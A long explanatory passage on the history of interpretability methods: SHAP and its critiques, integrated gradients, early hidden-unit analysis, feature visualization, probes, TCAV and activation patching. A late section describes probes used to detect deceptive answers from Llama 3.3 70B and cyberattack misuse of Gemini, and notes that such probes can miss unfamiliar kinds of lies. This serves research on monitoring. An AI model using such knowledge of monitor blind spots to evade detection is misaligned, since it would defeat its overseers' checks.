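The unique solution is the Shapley value. Most of the proof comes from a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restated the result in full. Lundberg and Lee concluded that the other methods in the class must sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency. But the theorem assumes an agreed definition of the model's output when a feature is absent, and the main dispute over SHAP began with this assumption.

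They also found a new way to calculate the values. LIME fits a weighted sum to altered copies of a case, and its inventors had chosen the weights of the copies by judgement. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice turns LIME's regression into a calculation of Shapley values. For a copy that keeps s of the M features, the weight is:

weight = (M − 1) / [(number of ways to choose s features from M) × s × (M − s)]

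With four features, copies that keep one or three of them get a weight of 1/4, and those that keep two get 1/8. Copies that keep all or none get infinite weight, which forces the sum to be exactly right for them. For Carla, if "absent" means having no job or no guarantor, the result is 0 + 0.5 × job + 0.5 × guarantor, whereas LIME gave each fact 0.33. This method, Kernel SHAP, reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling. Econometricians had published an equivalent formula in 1988, which the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

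To test whether the values agree with human judgement, Lundberg and Lee told people short stories and asked them to divide the credit. In one story, three men score 5, 4 and 0 in a quiz and together earn money equal to the highest score. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. In another, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom gets 1. The most common answers among the 52 people given the first story and the 30 given the second agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods. This is good evidence that people find Shapley's division fair, but the stories were simple, and nobody had to use the numbers to predict or correct a real model.

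### Fast values for trees

SHAP became popular largely because of a version for decision trees. Lenders, hospitals and insurers often use boosted trees on tables of named features, but Kernel SHAP was slow and only approximated the Shapley values. In February 2018, Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee published TreeSHAP, which calculates the values directly from the trees.

If the value of a feature is unknown, TreeSHAP follows both branches of any question about it and weights each branch by the share of training cases that took it. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches that leaf, so TreeSHAP can ignore the others. Shapley's weights depend only on the size of a group of features, so TreeSHAP can keep one running total for each group size as it goes down a path, instead of listing the groups. Because of additivity, it can then add up the results for all the trees.

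For T trees with up to L leaves each, a depth of D and M features, the number of steps falls roughly as follows:

listing every set: T × L × 2ᴹ

TreeSHAP: T × L × D²

For a model with 1,000 trees of 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 30 features, this cuts the number of steps from about 69 trillion to about 2.3 million. A bank could now explain every decision in its records and average the sizes of the attributions to rank the features across the whole model. By May 2025, researchers had cited the 2017 paper more than 34,000 times.

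### Games with countless small players

Another branch of the theory led to integrated gradients, which multiply a feature's change from a baseline by its average gradient along the way. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Economists used such games to model mass markets. Robert Aumann and Shapley published the full theory as a book in 1974.

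Imagine that each feature consists of a huge number of tiny pieces, and that the pieces arrive in random order. When a tenth of all the pieces have arrived, almost exactly a tenth of each feature's pieces are there, because the numbers are so large. Nearly every order therefore follows the straight line from zero to the full input. What the next piece adds depends on the gradient at that point of the line, so a feature's total share is:

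share of feature i = xᵢ × average gradient for feature i on the line from 0 to x

This formula is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced their method for neural networks in 2017, about half a century after the formula first appeared, and acknowledged the connection.

The ordinary Shapley value and the Aumann-Shapley value can differ. For f = a² × b, with a = 1, b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the ordinary Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because neither produces anything without the other. The average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input is 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, so the Aumann-Shapley value gives a twice as much as b. The ordinary value treats each feature as either fully present or absent, so it ignores how the output changes in between.

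### What an absent feature means

A feature can't be removed from a model the way a player can leave a game, because the model requires a value for every feature. Suppose a model outputs x1, and the data contain a second feature, x2, that always equals x1. Both features average 0, and the case to explain has x1 = x2 = 1.

The interventional convention replaces absent features with values drawn from the data without regard to the features that are present. It is called interventional because this amounts to setting the inputs by hand. The conditional convention uses the expected output given the known features. Someone who knows that x2 is 1 can infer that x1 is 1 too.

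| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional shares are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The conditional shares are 1/2 each, although the model never uses x2. Each set of shares satisfies Shapley's axioms for its own game.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional expectations, but these are hard to estimate, so they suggested assuming that features are independent. The assumption turns the calculation into the interventional one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the SHAP software still uses interventional values by default. For a weighted sum, they have a simple form:

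attribution of feature i = weight × (value of feature i − its average)

In 2019, Kjersti Aas and colleagues proposed a better way to estimate the conditional version when features are correlated. Dominik Janzing and colleagues replied in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the conditional version was the wrong thing to estimate. They argued that explaining a model is a causal question about what happens to the output when somebody changes an input. On this view, the correct definition was the one the software had been using as an approximation. In *The Explanation Game*, Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly similarly criticized giving credit to features that play no role in a model.

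Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that there are several ways to turn a model into a game, each with its own Shapley values, so the uniqueness theorem does not determine a single explanation. They favoured comparing the case being explained with an explicit baseline, a method that never gives credit to a feature the model does not use. The user has to choose the baseline, as with integrated gradients.

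Like partial dependence plots, the interventional convention runs the model on cases that never occur, such as x2 = 1 with x1 = 0. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues criticized the interventional convention for this and the other convention for giving credit to features the model does not use. They concluded that fixing either would require causal knowledge that users seldom have. They also doubted that a fair division of credit is what people want from an explanation. For example, an applicant who learns that income contributed −1.5 to a score still does not know how much more they would need to earn.

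In 2020 Hugh Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, answered that the choice depends on the purpose, and distinguished explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". A borrower who was refused a loan needs to know which inputs the bank's model used, so interventional values suit that purpose better. A biologist looking for genes involved in a disease may prefer to see every gene that carries the information, even if the model used only one of them. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that one convention is wrong. A chart of SHAP values is therefore incomplete unless the convention is stated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly compares attribution methods by five choices, one of which is what it means for a feature to be absent.

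In the bank's case, the choice between conditional and interventional values can have legal consequences. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not race, and the two are correlated. Conditional values attribute part of the prediction to race, while interventional values attribute none of it. An auditor could mistake the conditional result for evidence of direct discrimination, or the interventional result for proof that the model treats racial groups alike.

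### Limits on what the numbers can tell

Even with the convention settled, two models can have identical attributions but respond in opposite ways to a change in a feature. For example, if a single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a model that outputs x and a model that outputs −x both have an average output of 0. Both also output 0 when x = 0, so x has an attribution of 0 in that case. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

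The theorem that limits integrated gradients, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau and colleagues, also shows that such pairs are not rare in flexible classes of models. For any behaviour near a case and any attribution, there is a model in the class with both. The theorem covers every method that respects additivity and whose attributions add up to the difference from the average or baseline, which includes SHAP. SHAP compares the case with inputs that may be far away, where a flexible model can do anything without altering its behaviour near the case. The theorem does not apply to weighted sums, because their behaviour in one place fixes their behaviour everywhere.

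*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls its result bleaker because it concerns very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. No list of scores for individual features can represent what these functions do, but scores for groups of features can, which suggests a remedy.

### A score of zero for the deciding feature

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who use logic to prove properties of models, criticized SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (February 2023). They argued that exact Shapley values can give credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction and none to features that decide it. They count a feature as relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction.

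Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. If x1 is 1, the model outputs 1. If x1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 when x2 is 1 and −0.5 when x2 is 0. The case to explain has x1 = x2 = 1, so the output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it. The average outputs are:

nothing known: 0.75

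x1 known: 1

x2 known: 1.25

both known: 1

Learning x1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, but learning x1 after x2 lowers the expected output by 0.25, so the Shapley value of x1 is 0. Learning x2 first adds 0.5 and learning it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Anyone who reads these values as importance would conclude that only x2 mattered.

An early objection was that such examples used models with a few discrete outputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the examples to regression models whose output changes smoothly with the features.

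Defenders of SHAP can also say that Shapley values and relevance measure different things and need not agree. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average, while relevance concerns what guarantees the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva considered this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) and found it mystifying that such numbers could have a meaning that would not mislead people. They pointed to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence gets a contribution of 0.

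However, that statement is true of the example. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of 0 only for a feature that never changes the output, and x2 does change it when x1 is 0. A feature with a score of 0 may still affect the output, because its positive and negative effects can cancel. The scores therefore correctly describe how the expected output changes as the features become known. The critics are right that many users think the scores measure something else, and that users can't see this mistake from a zero-length bar on a chart.

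Létoffé and colleagues also quote researchers who defend SHAP by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. They reply to these researchers that a method's popularity cannot show that it is rigorous, and that scientists should reassess the main conclusions they drew with SHAP. The best evidence would be a count of how often a SHAP ranking led to a false conclusion in practice, but neither side has made one.

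The critics accept Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) attributes the problem to the game to which SHAP applies it, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) describes a replacement game, in which a set of features is worth 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the sets containing x1 are worth 1 and the others 0, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0.

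Nobody can check every possible input to a complicated model, so the critics' program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and focuses on the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation", but their averages range from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers, where having only four features leaves less room for disagreement. A low overlap does not show which program is right. nuSHAP treats a combination of feature values as guaranteeing the model's output if no other case in the sample shares it, and such combinations are easy to find in data with hundreds of features.

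### Correlated features and repeated runs

Recent work has concentrated on why SHAP's rankings vary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. Equally accurate models may rely on either of two such features, such as salary and monthly pay, but a complete ranking must put one above the other. In a simulation with two correlated features of equal effect, their order flipped about half the time with both versions of SHAP tested, as expected for a tie. But when the effects differed by 0.1, the order still flipped 48 per cent of the time with one version and 34 per cent with the other.

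The Shapley value also gives credit to redundant features that could be left out. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and X3 affects the outcome, with new random variation at each step. Once X3 is known, the other two features add no information about the outcome. Yet the shares, averaged over all six orders, are 1/3 for X1, 5/6 for X2 and 11/6 for X3. The positive score of X1 is misleading for a scientist choosing which measurements to keep. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a related criticism by Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman, who argue that the size of a Shapley value has no tangible meaning because the weighting is complicated.

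*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that someone can change a feature's importance rank by altering how it is encoded, for example by grouping ages into chosen bands. A lender could use this to make age look less important to an auditor.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes three reasons the same applicant may get different explanations: the random choice of feature sets, the random choice of background cases that fill in for absent features, and the randomness of training. A bank can reduce the first two by running SHAP for longer and using more background cases. The third remains because a retrained model may reach the same decision in a different way.

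Language models add another source of variation because they may answer the same prompt differently each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) applies the Shapley value to these models. An exact calculation for a prompt with 20 parts requires 1,048,576 versions of it. Because the answers can vary, a part that has no effect can still get a nonzero score by chance. A user can remove this variation by making the model always pick its most likely next word, but the scores then explain only that way of running the model.

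## When did researchers start to examine what a network represents inside?

Researchers were examining the inside of trained networks by 1986. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described back-propagation, which computes the gradient of a network's error for every weight and made networks with hidden units practical to train. The training data show what the output should be but not what a hidden unit should do, so the researchers looked inside their networks to see what the hidden units had learned.

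### Reading weights by hand

One of their networks had six inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to detect whether the row was symmetrical. It had two hidden units and learned the task in 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. One hidden unit had these weights from the six inputs:

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The other hidden unit had almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed. In each unit, weights at equal distances from the middle canceled, so any symmetrical row, such as 1 0 1 1 0 1, gave both units a total of 0. Each unit's negative constant kept it off, and the output came on by default. For any other row, the total was positive for one hidden unit, which came on and suppressed the output.

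The sizes of the weights are also roughly in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, so each of the eight possible left halves gives a different total, and only its mirror image can cancel it. With weights of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, the row 1 0 0 0 1 0 would add up to 0 and the network would wrongly accept it. This explanation is complete, and anyone can check it against all 64 rows. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues call the 1986 paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned.

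A second network learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with identical family trees. It was given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the relative. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. Each of the 24 people had a separate input, and the data did not label anyone's nationality or generation. But a diagram of the weights from these inputs to six hidden units showed that one unit mainly distinguished the two nationalities, another encoded the generation and a third encoded the branch of the family. To make the weights easier to read, the researchers had shrunk every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that only useful weights stayed large.

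In 1988, Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski examined a network that classified sonar echoes from objects on the seabed as coming from a metal cylinder or a rock of similar shape. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes how they multiplied each input by its weight to see what turned a hidden unit on. The weights for the highest and lowest frequencies were negative, so wide-band echoes, typical of cylinders, turned the hidden units off, while narrow-band echoes, typical of rocks, turned them on. The network classified an echo as a rock if any hidden unit responded even weakly, and as a cylinder if none did. The hidden units responded to different central frequencies, which let the network recognise rocks with different echo peaks.

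Baron also describes a network by Bochereau and Bourgine that chose the opening bid in bridge. Four of its hidden units each specialised in one suit, and the input to another rose in proportion to the number of points in the hand. By August 1989, the subject had reached the computer magazine *BYTE*, which published Touretzky and Pomerleau's *What's hidden in the hidden units?*

### Clustering activations

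Reading weights becomes impractical when a computation is spread across hundreds of hidden units. Researchers can instead record the activations for many inputs and see which inputs produce similar ones. In 1987, Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did this for NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. They treated each list of activations as a point in space and repeatedly merged the nearest groups of points. The vowels formed one large group and the consonants another.

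Jeffrey Elman's *Finding Structure in Time*, a 1988 technical report published in a journal in 1990, examined a network that predicted the next word in simple sentences. Elman averaged the network's hidden activations for each word over all its contexts, then clustered the averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs and, among the nouns, living things from objects. The network's only information about grammar or meaning came from the order of the words.

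Clusters can misrepresent what a network does. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, studied a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units, trained on 2,998 short words. Clustering grouped "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", as if the network had learned only the usual spelling rules, but the network pronounced all its training words correctly. Clustering counts every hidden unit equally, even though the network's output weights make some units matter more than others.

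### The input that most excites a unit

A more direct way to find out what a unit detects is to search for an input that activates it strongly. The search uses the same gradients as training, but it holds the weights fixed and changes the input. Ronald Williams proposed it in a 1986 conference paper on inverting a network. Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann developed it in *Inversion of Multilayer Nets* (1989) as a tool for examining trained networks. They started from some input x and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce the squared difference from a chosen output:

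minimise over x: Σⱼ (output j for x − target for output j)²

Linden and Kindermann pointed out that the input an inversion finds depends on where it starts. In the small loan network, for example, Ana scores 2 with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $20,000. An applicant who earned about $6,700 and owed nothing would also score 2. An inversion that started near one of these inputs would be unlikely to find the other.

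In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in Montreal applied the search to single hidden units in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and called it activation maximisation:

maximise over x: activation of the unit, with the size of x fixed

Without the limit on size, there may be no maximum. For example, unit A in the loan network computes max(0, income − 2 × debt), which keeps growing as income grows. Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. Different random starting points usually led to much the same pattern, which suggested that a unit deep in a network could respond most strongly to a pattern that people can describe.

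Limiting the size of the input does not make it realistic. If income² + debt² must equal 25, unit A's activation is highest for an income of about $22,400 and a debt of about −$44,700, but no applicant has a negative debt. Photographs have the same problem on a much larger scale, because almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues generated pictures that maximised a large image network's class scores minus a penalty for extreme pixel values. Some showed ghostly, repeated outlines of the right object. But in December 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that a network classified as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence, although they looked like noise or abstract patterns to people.

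A useful search therefore needs regularisation, meaning extra terms or restrictions that keep the result close to the kind of picture the network was trained on:

maximise over x: activation of the unit − λ × penalty for unnatural pictures

A common penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which are usually small in photographs, and λ sets how much it counts.

Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka of Google made these pictures famous in June 2015. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image to maximise the network's score for "dumbbell" while requiring neighbouring pixels to be similar. The pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms, presumably because the training photographs often included someone lifting the weights. The three researchers also started from ordinary photographs and strengthened whatever a layer already responded to, which filled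 clouds with animals and towers. People used the code, released as DeepDream, far more for art than for diagnosis.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, compared different kinds of regularisation and popularised the name "feature visualization", which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already used in the title of a 2016 paper. Here a "feature" is whatever a unit detects, not an input to the model. One technique shifts, rotates and rescales the picture slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep the activation high. Another adjusts the waves of brightness that make up the picture instead of its separate pixels, which favours large shapes over speckle. The researchers also searched for several different pictures for the same unit. One unit responded to the faces of two kinds of animal and to the bodies of cars, so a single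 picture of it would have been misleading.

Stronger regularisation makes the pictures easier to recognise, but more of what people see then comes from the researchers' assumptions. In 2020, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how informative the pictures are by showing people examples of what activated a unit and asking which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. People were right 82 per cent of the time when the examples were synthetic pictures and 92 per cent when they were ordinary photographs. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone could alter a network so that its visualisations displayed arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on real photographs stayed almost the same.

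### Probes

The methods so far leave it to a person to recognise what a unit or cluster stands for. A probe starts with a property that the researcher already has in mind, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher records a network's activations for many examples and trains a small classifier to predict the property from them. The network itself does not change. For a list of activations h, the usual probe is a weighted sum:

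score for property = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + constant

If the probe predicts the property correctly for new examples, the activations contain information about it.

Researchers began examining what networks represent before the practice had its current name. In 1992, Wiles and Ollila applied discriminant analysis to hidden activations. This statistical method finds the weighted sum that best separates known groups. Bullinaria used it in 1994 to find how his network distinguished the long "i" in "pint" from the short one in "hit". He measured the separation as the share of variation that lay between the groups, where 1 was perfect. With 160 words, the result was 1.0000, but he got the same result after assigning the words to two groups at random.

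With all 511 relevant examples in the training data, the separation was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones. But the weighted sum failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly. In a later version of the work, *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria compared the direction of the weighted sum with the one that the network's output weights used for the two sounds. The angle between them was 113 degrees, so the separation found by the analysis had little to do with the network's own. In a network with only 30 hidden units, the angle was 24 degrees. Bullinaria suggested testing random groups to check how reliable such results are.

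Probing spread through language research after 2015, when many researchers began to share the same trained models, which often started from word embeddings. In 2015, Arne Köhn trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties, such as part of speech, from embeddings in several languages. Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries and cities, such as population, from the embeddings of their names. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) date the first probes of language networks' hidden activations to 2016. Many early studies found that lower layers represented local properties of the text.

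Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio gave the method its current name in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (October 2016). They attached a separate probe to every layer of an image network and trained each one to predict the picture's class. The probes' accuracy rose steadily from the first layers to the last.

Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it can lose information about the picture but cannot add any. The pixels already contain everything needed to recognise a dog, but no weighted sum of pixels can do it reliably. Alain and Bengio's probes therefore measured how far the network had reorganised the information into a form that a weighted sum could use.

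### Control tasks

If a probe can learn a task by itself, its accuracy may reveal little about the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, without careful experimental design, many probing methods seemed to find more information in random embeddings than in trained ones. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their method resembles Bullinaria's random groups.

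Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and uses it wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be in category 12 and "run" always in category 3. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the words and memorising their categories. Hewitt and Liang defined:

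selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got much of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. With the weighted sum, ELMo's second layer gave an accuracy of 96.6 per cent, slightly lower than the first layer's, but a higher selectivity, 31.4. The first layer may therefore have given slightly higher accuracy because individual words are easier to identify there.

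Even a highly selective probe does not show that the network uses the information it detects. In the two-unit network on which Garson's method failed, h1 = 2a + b and h2 = 2a − b. The output is h1 − h2, which equals 2b, so a has no effect on it. A probe can still recover a exactly by calculating (h1 + h2) / 4. In 2020, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained language networks on tasks for which a property such as verb tense was irrelevant, and found that probes could still detect the property. To test whether a network uses information, researchers have to alter the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes. This became a separate line of research.

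### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (April 2017), by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, replaced the human judgement of what a unit detects with a score. Earlier, Zhou and colleagues had asked people recruited online to describe the pictures that activated a unit most. The new method used about 63,000 pictures in which people had already marked the regions showing nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, it works as follows:

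1. Run the network on every picture and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the picture and mark the region where the activation exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the regions for each concept:

overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

The areas are totals over the whole collection. The method labels a unit as a detector of the concept it overlaps most, provided the overlap is above 0.04. This standard is much looser than the word "detector" suggests. For example, if a unit's marked regions cover 100,000 pixels, the lamps in the collection cover 200,000, and 30,000 pixels are in both, the overlap is 30,000 / 270,000, or about 0.11. The unit counts as a lamp detector, even though it misses 85 per cent of the area of the lamps and 70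 per cent of the area it marks is something else.

Bau and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise scenes contained detectors for many objects that their training labels never mentioned. To test whether individual units had any special significance, they replaced the units of a layer with random mixtures of them, which preserved all the information and the network's ability to classify pictures. The mixtures matched far fewer concepts than the original units, so the match between units and concepts was not just a by-product of accurate classification. But the method can find only concepts that somebody has marked in the pictures. A unit that matches none of them may detect something nobody marked, or it may represent a concept jointly with many other units.

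### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues at Google combined probes with gradients in a method called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. They released the paper in November 2017 and presented it at a conference in 2018. TCAV measures whether a concept, such as stripes, affects a network's score for a class, such as "zebra". The concept can belong to a whole layer instead of a single unit:

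1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a weighted sum to separate the two sets. Its weights form the concept activation vector, which points from the random pictures towards the striped ones.
4. For each of many zebra pictures, calculate how the "zebra" score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
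5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

The calculation in the fourth step multiplies each activation's gradient by the corresponding number in the vector v and adds up the results:

sensitivity = gradient₁ × v₁ + gradient₂ × v₂ + …

The first three steps are an ordinary probe, and the fourth checks whether the output responds to what the probe found. In the two-unit example, the probe for a has the direction (1, 1), and the gradient of the output is (1, −1). The sensitivity is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which correctly shows that the output does not depend on a.

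A vector for random pictures can also give a high score by chance, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and kept only concepts whose scores differed significantly from those of random pictures. For the class "dumbbell", the concept "arms" had a high score, which agreed with the DeepDream pictures.

The researchers also tested TCAV on a case where they knew the answer. They trained networks on photographs with captions written in the picture and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to find out how much each network relied on the photograph. TCAV scores closely followed the results. People who looked at saliency maps of the same networks correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

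A TCAV score depends on the example pictures. If all the striped examples are fabrics, the vector may represent fabric instead of stripes. The score also ignores the size of each change, so a concept that raises every zebra score slightly gets the same TCAV score as one that raises them a lot. Like any gradient, the sensitivity describes only small changes.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Probes are now used to monitor language models as well as to study what the models represent. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect deceptive answers. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to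 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still did not consider this good enough for a reliable defence.

In January 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that detect attempts to misuse the company's Gemini models for cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, so the group developed new designs and trained them on more varied examples. Google used the results in public versions of Gemini. The group found that combining probes with a language model that also checked for misuse gave the best balance between accuracy and the amount of computation needed.

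Such a monitor can work without showing how the model reached its answer. If a probe reliably detects requests for help with a cyberattack, the company can block them whether or not the model uses the information that the probe reads. But a probe trained on examples of lying may have learned to recognise their topic or style, and it would then miss lies of a different kind. A control task with random labels would not reveal this, so the company has to test the probe on kinds of deception absent from its training data.

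## When did researchers begin to intervene on a network's internal parts?

Researchers were removing units from trained networks by 1988, but mostly to make the networks smaller. Mueller and colleagues see the first signs of the current research in 2017 and 2018, when several groups changed activations to find out what they do. In April 2017, for example, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported a unit that tracked whether a product review was favourable. When they fixed the unit at one extreme or the other, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. Experiments like this can show whether a network uses the information in its activations, which probes don't show.

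### Changing what a probe reads

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a probe to change a network as well as to read it. They studied a language model that reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the verb has to agree with "estimate", several words earlier. Their method worked as follows:

1. Train a probe to predict from the activations whether the verb should be singular or plural.
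2. Stop the model just after the subject and compare the probe's prediction with the correct answer.
3. Shift the activations slightly in the direction that reduces the probe's error, using the gradient of that error.
4. Let the model read the rest of the sentence.

In the example, the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", and after the shift it gave "suggests" the higher probability. On 41 natural sentences, its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, or about three more sentences correct. On 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent.

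This shows that the model used the information the probe had found. In the two-unit network from the previous section, which ignores the input a, a shift like this would change the probe's reading of a but not the output. This is not a way to build a better language model, because the experimenters supplied the correct answer.

### Switching units on and off

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, intervened on networks that generate pictures. They first matched units to objects, as in Network Dissection. Then they switched groups of units off, by setting them to zero, or on, by setting them to a fixed value typical of the object. For trees, they measured:

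average causal effect = average tree area with the units on − average tree area with the units off

In a network that generated images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, and switching off other groups of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggested that the network had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Switching on the "door" units added a door in a matching style to a building but had no effect in the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on the rest of the picture, and later layers can cancel it.

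They also found 20 units that produced visual glitches. After they switched these off, people judged the new pictures more realistic than the originals in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. Switching off 20 randomly chosen units gave 49.9 per cent, so removing units does not improve pictures in general.

### Direct and indirect effects

Medical statisticians had a way to measure how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's indirect effect on the disease is the part that works through the aspirin, and its direct effect is the rest. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined such effects in 1992, and Judea Pearl gave a general version in 2001.

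For a network, the indirect effect of an input change through a unit is the change in the output when the input stays the same but the unit takes the value it would have had on the changed input. The small loan network shows how to calculate it. Ben earns $30,000 and owes $20,000. If he owed $10,000, his score would be 3 instead of −1. Researchers call the run with the desired output the clean run and the other one the corrupted run. They copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, which is called activation patching:

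| Run | Unit A | Unit B | Score = 3 × A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: debt of $10,000 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupted: debt of $20,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Corrupted, with unit A from the clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total effect of the lower debt is 3 − (−1) = 4, and the indirect effect through unit A is 2 − (−1) = 3. The share recovered is:

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75 per cent

The direct effect is how much the score changes if the debt falls but unit A stays at 0. The score is then 0, so the direct effect is 1. The two effects add up to 4 because the score is a weighted sum of the units.

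The effects measured for individual units do not always add up. Suppose either of two units is enough to turn an output on, and both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Copying either unit's "on" value into the corrupted run fully restores the output, but copying either unit's "off" value into the clean run changes nothing. The same unit therefore appears all-important in one experiment and irrelevant in the other. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda pointed out this difference in a 2024 guide to the method.

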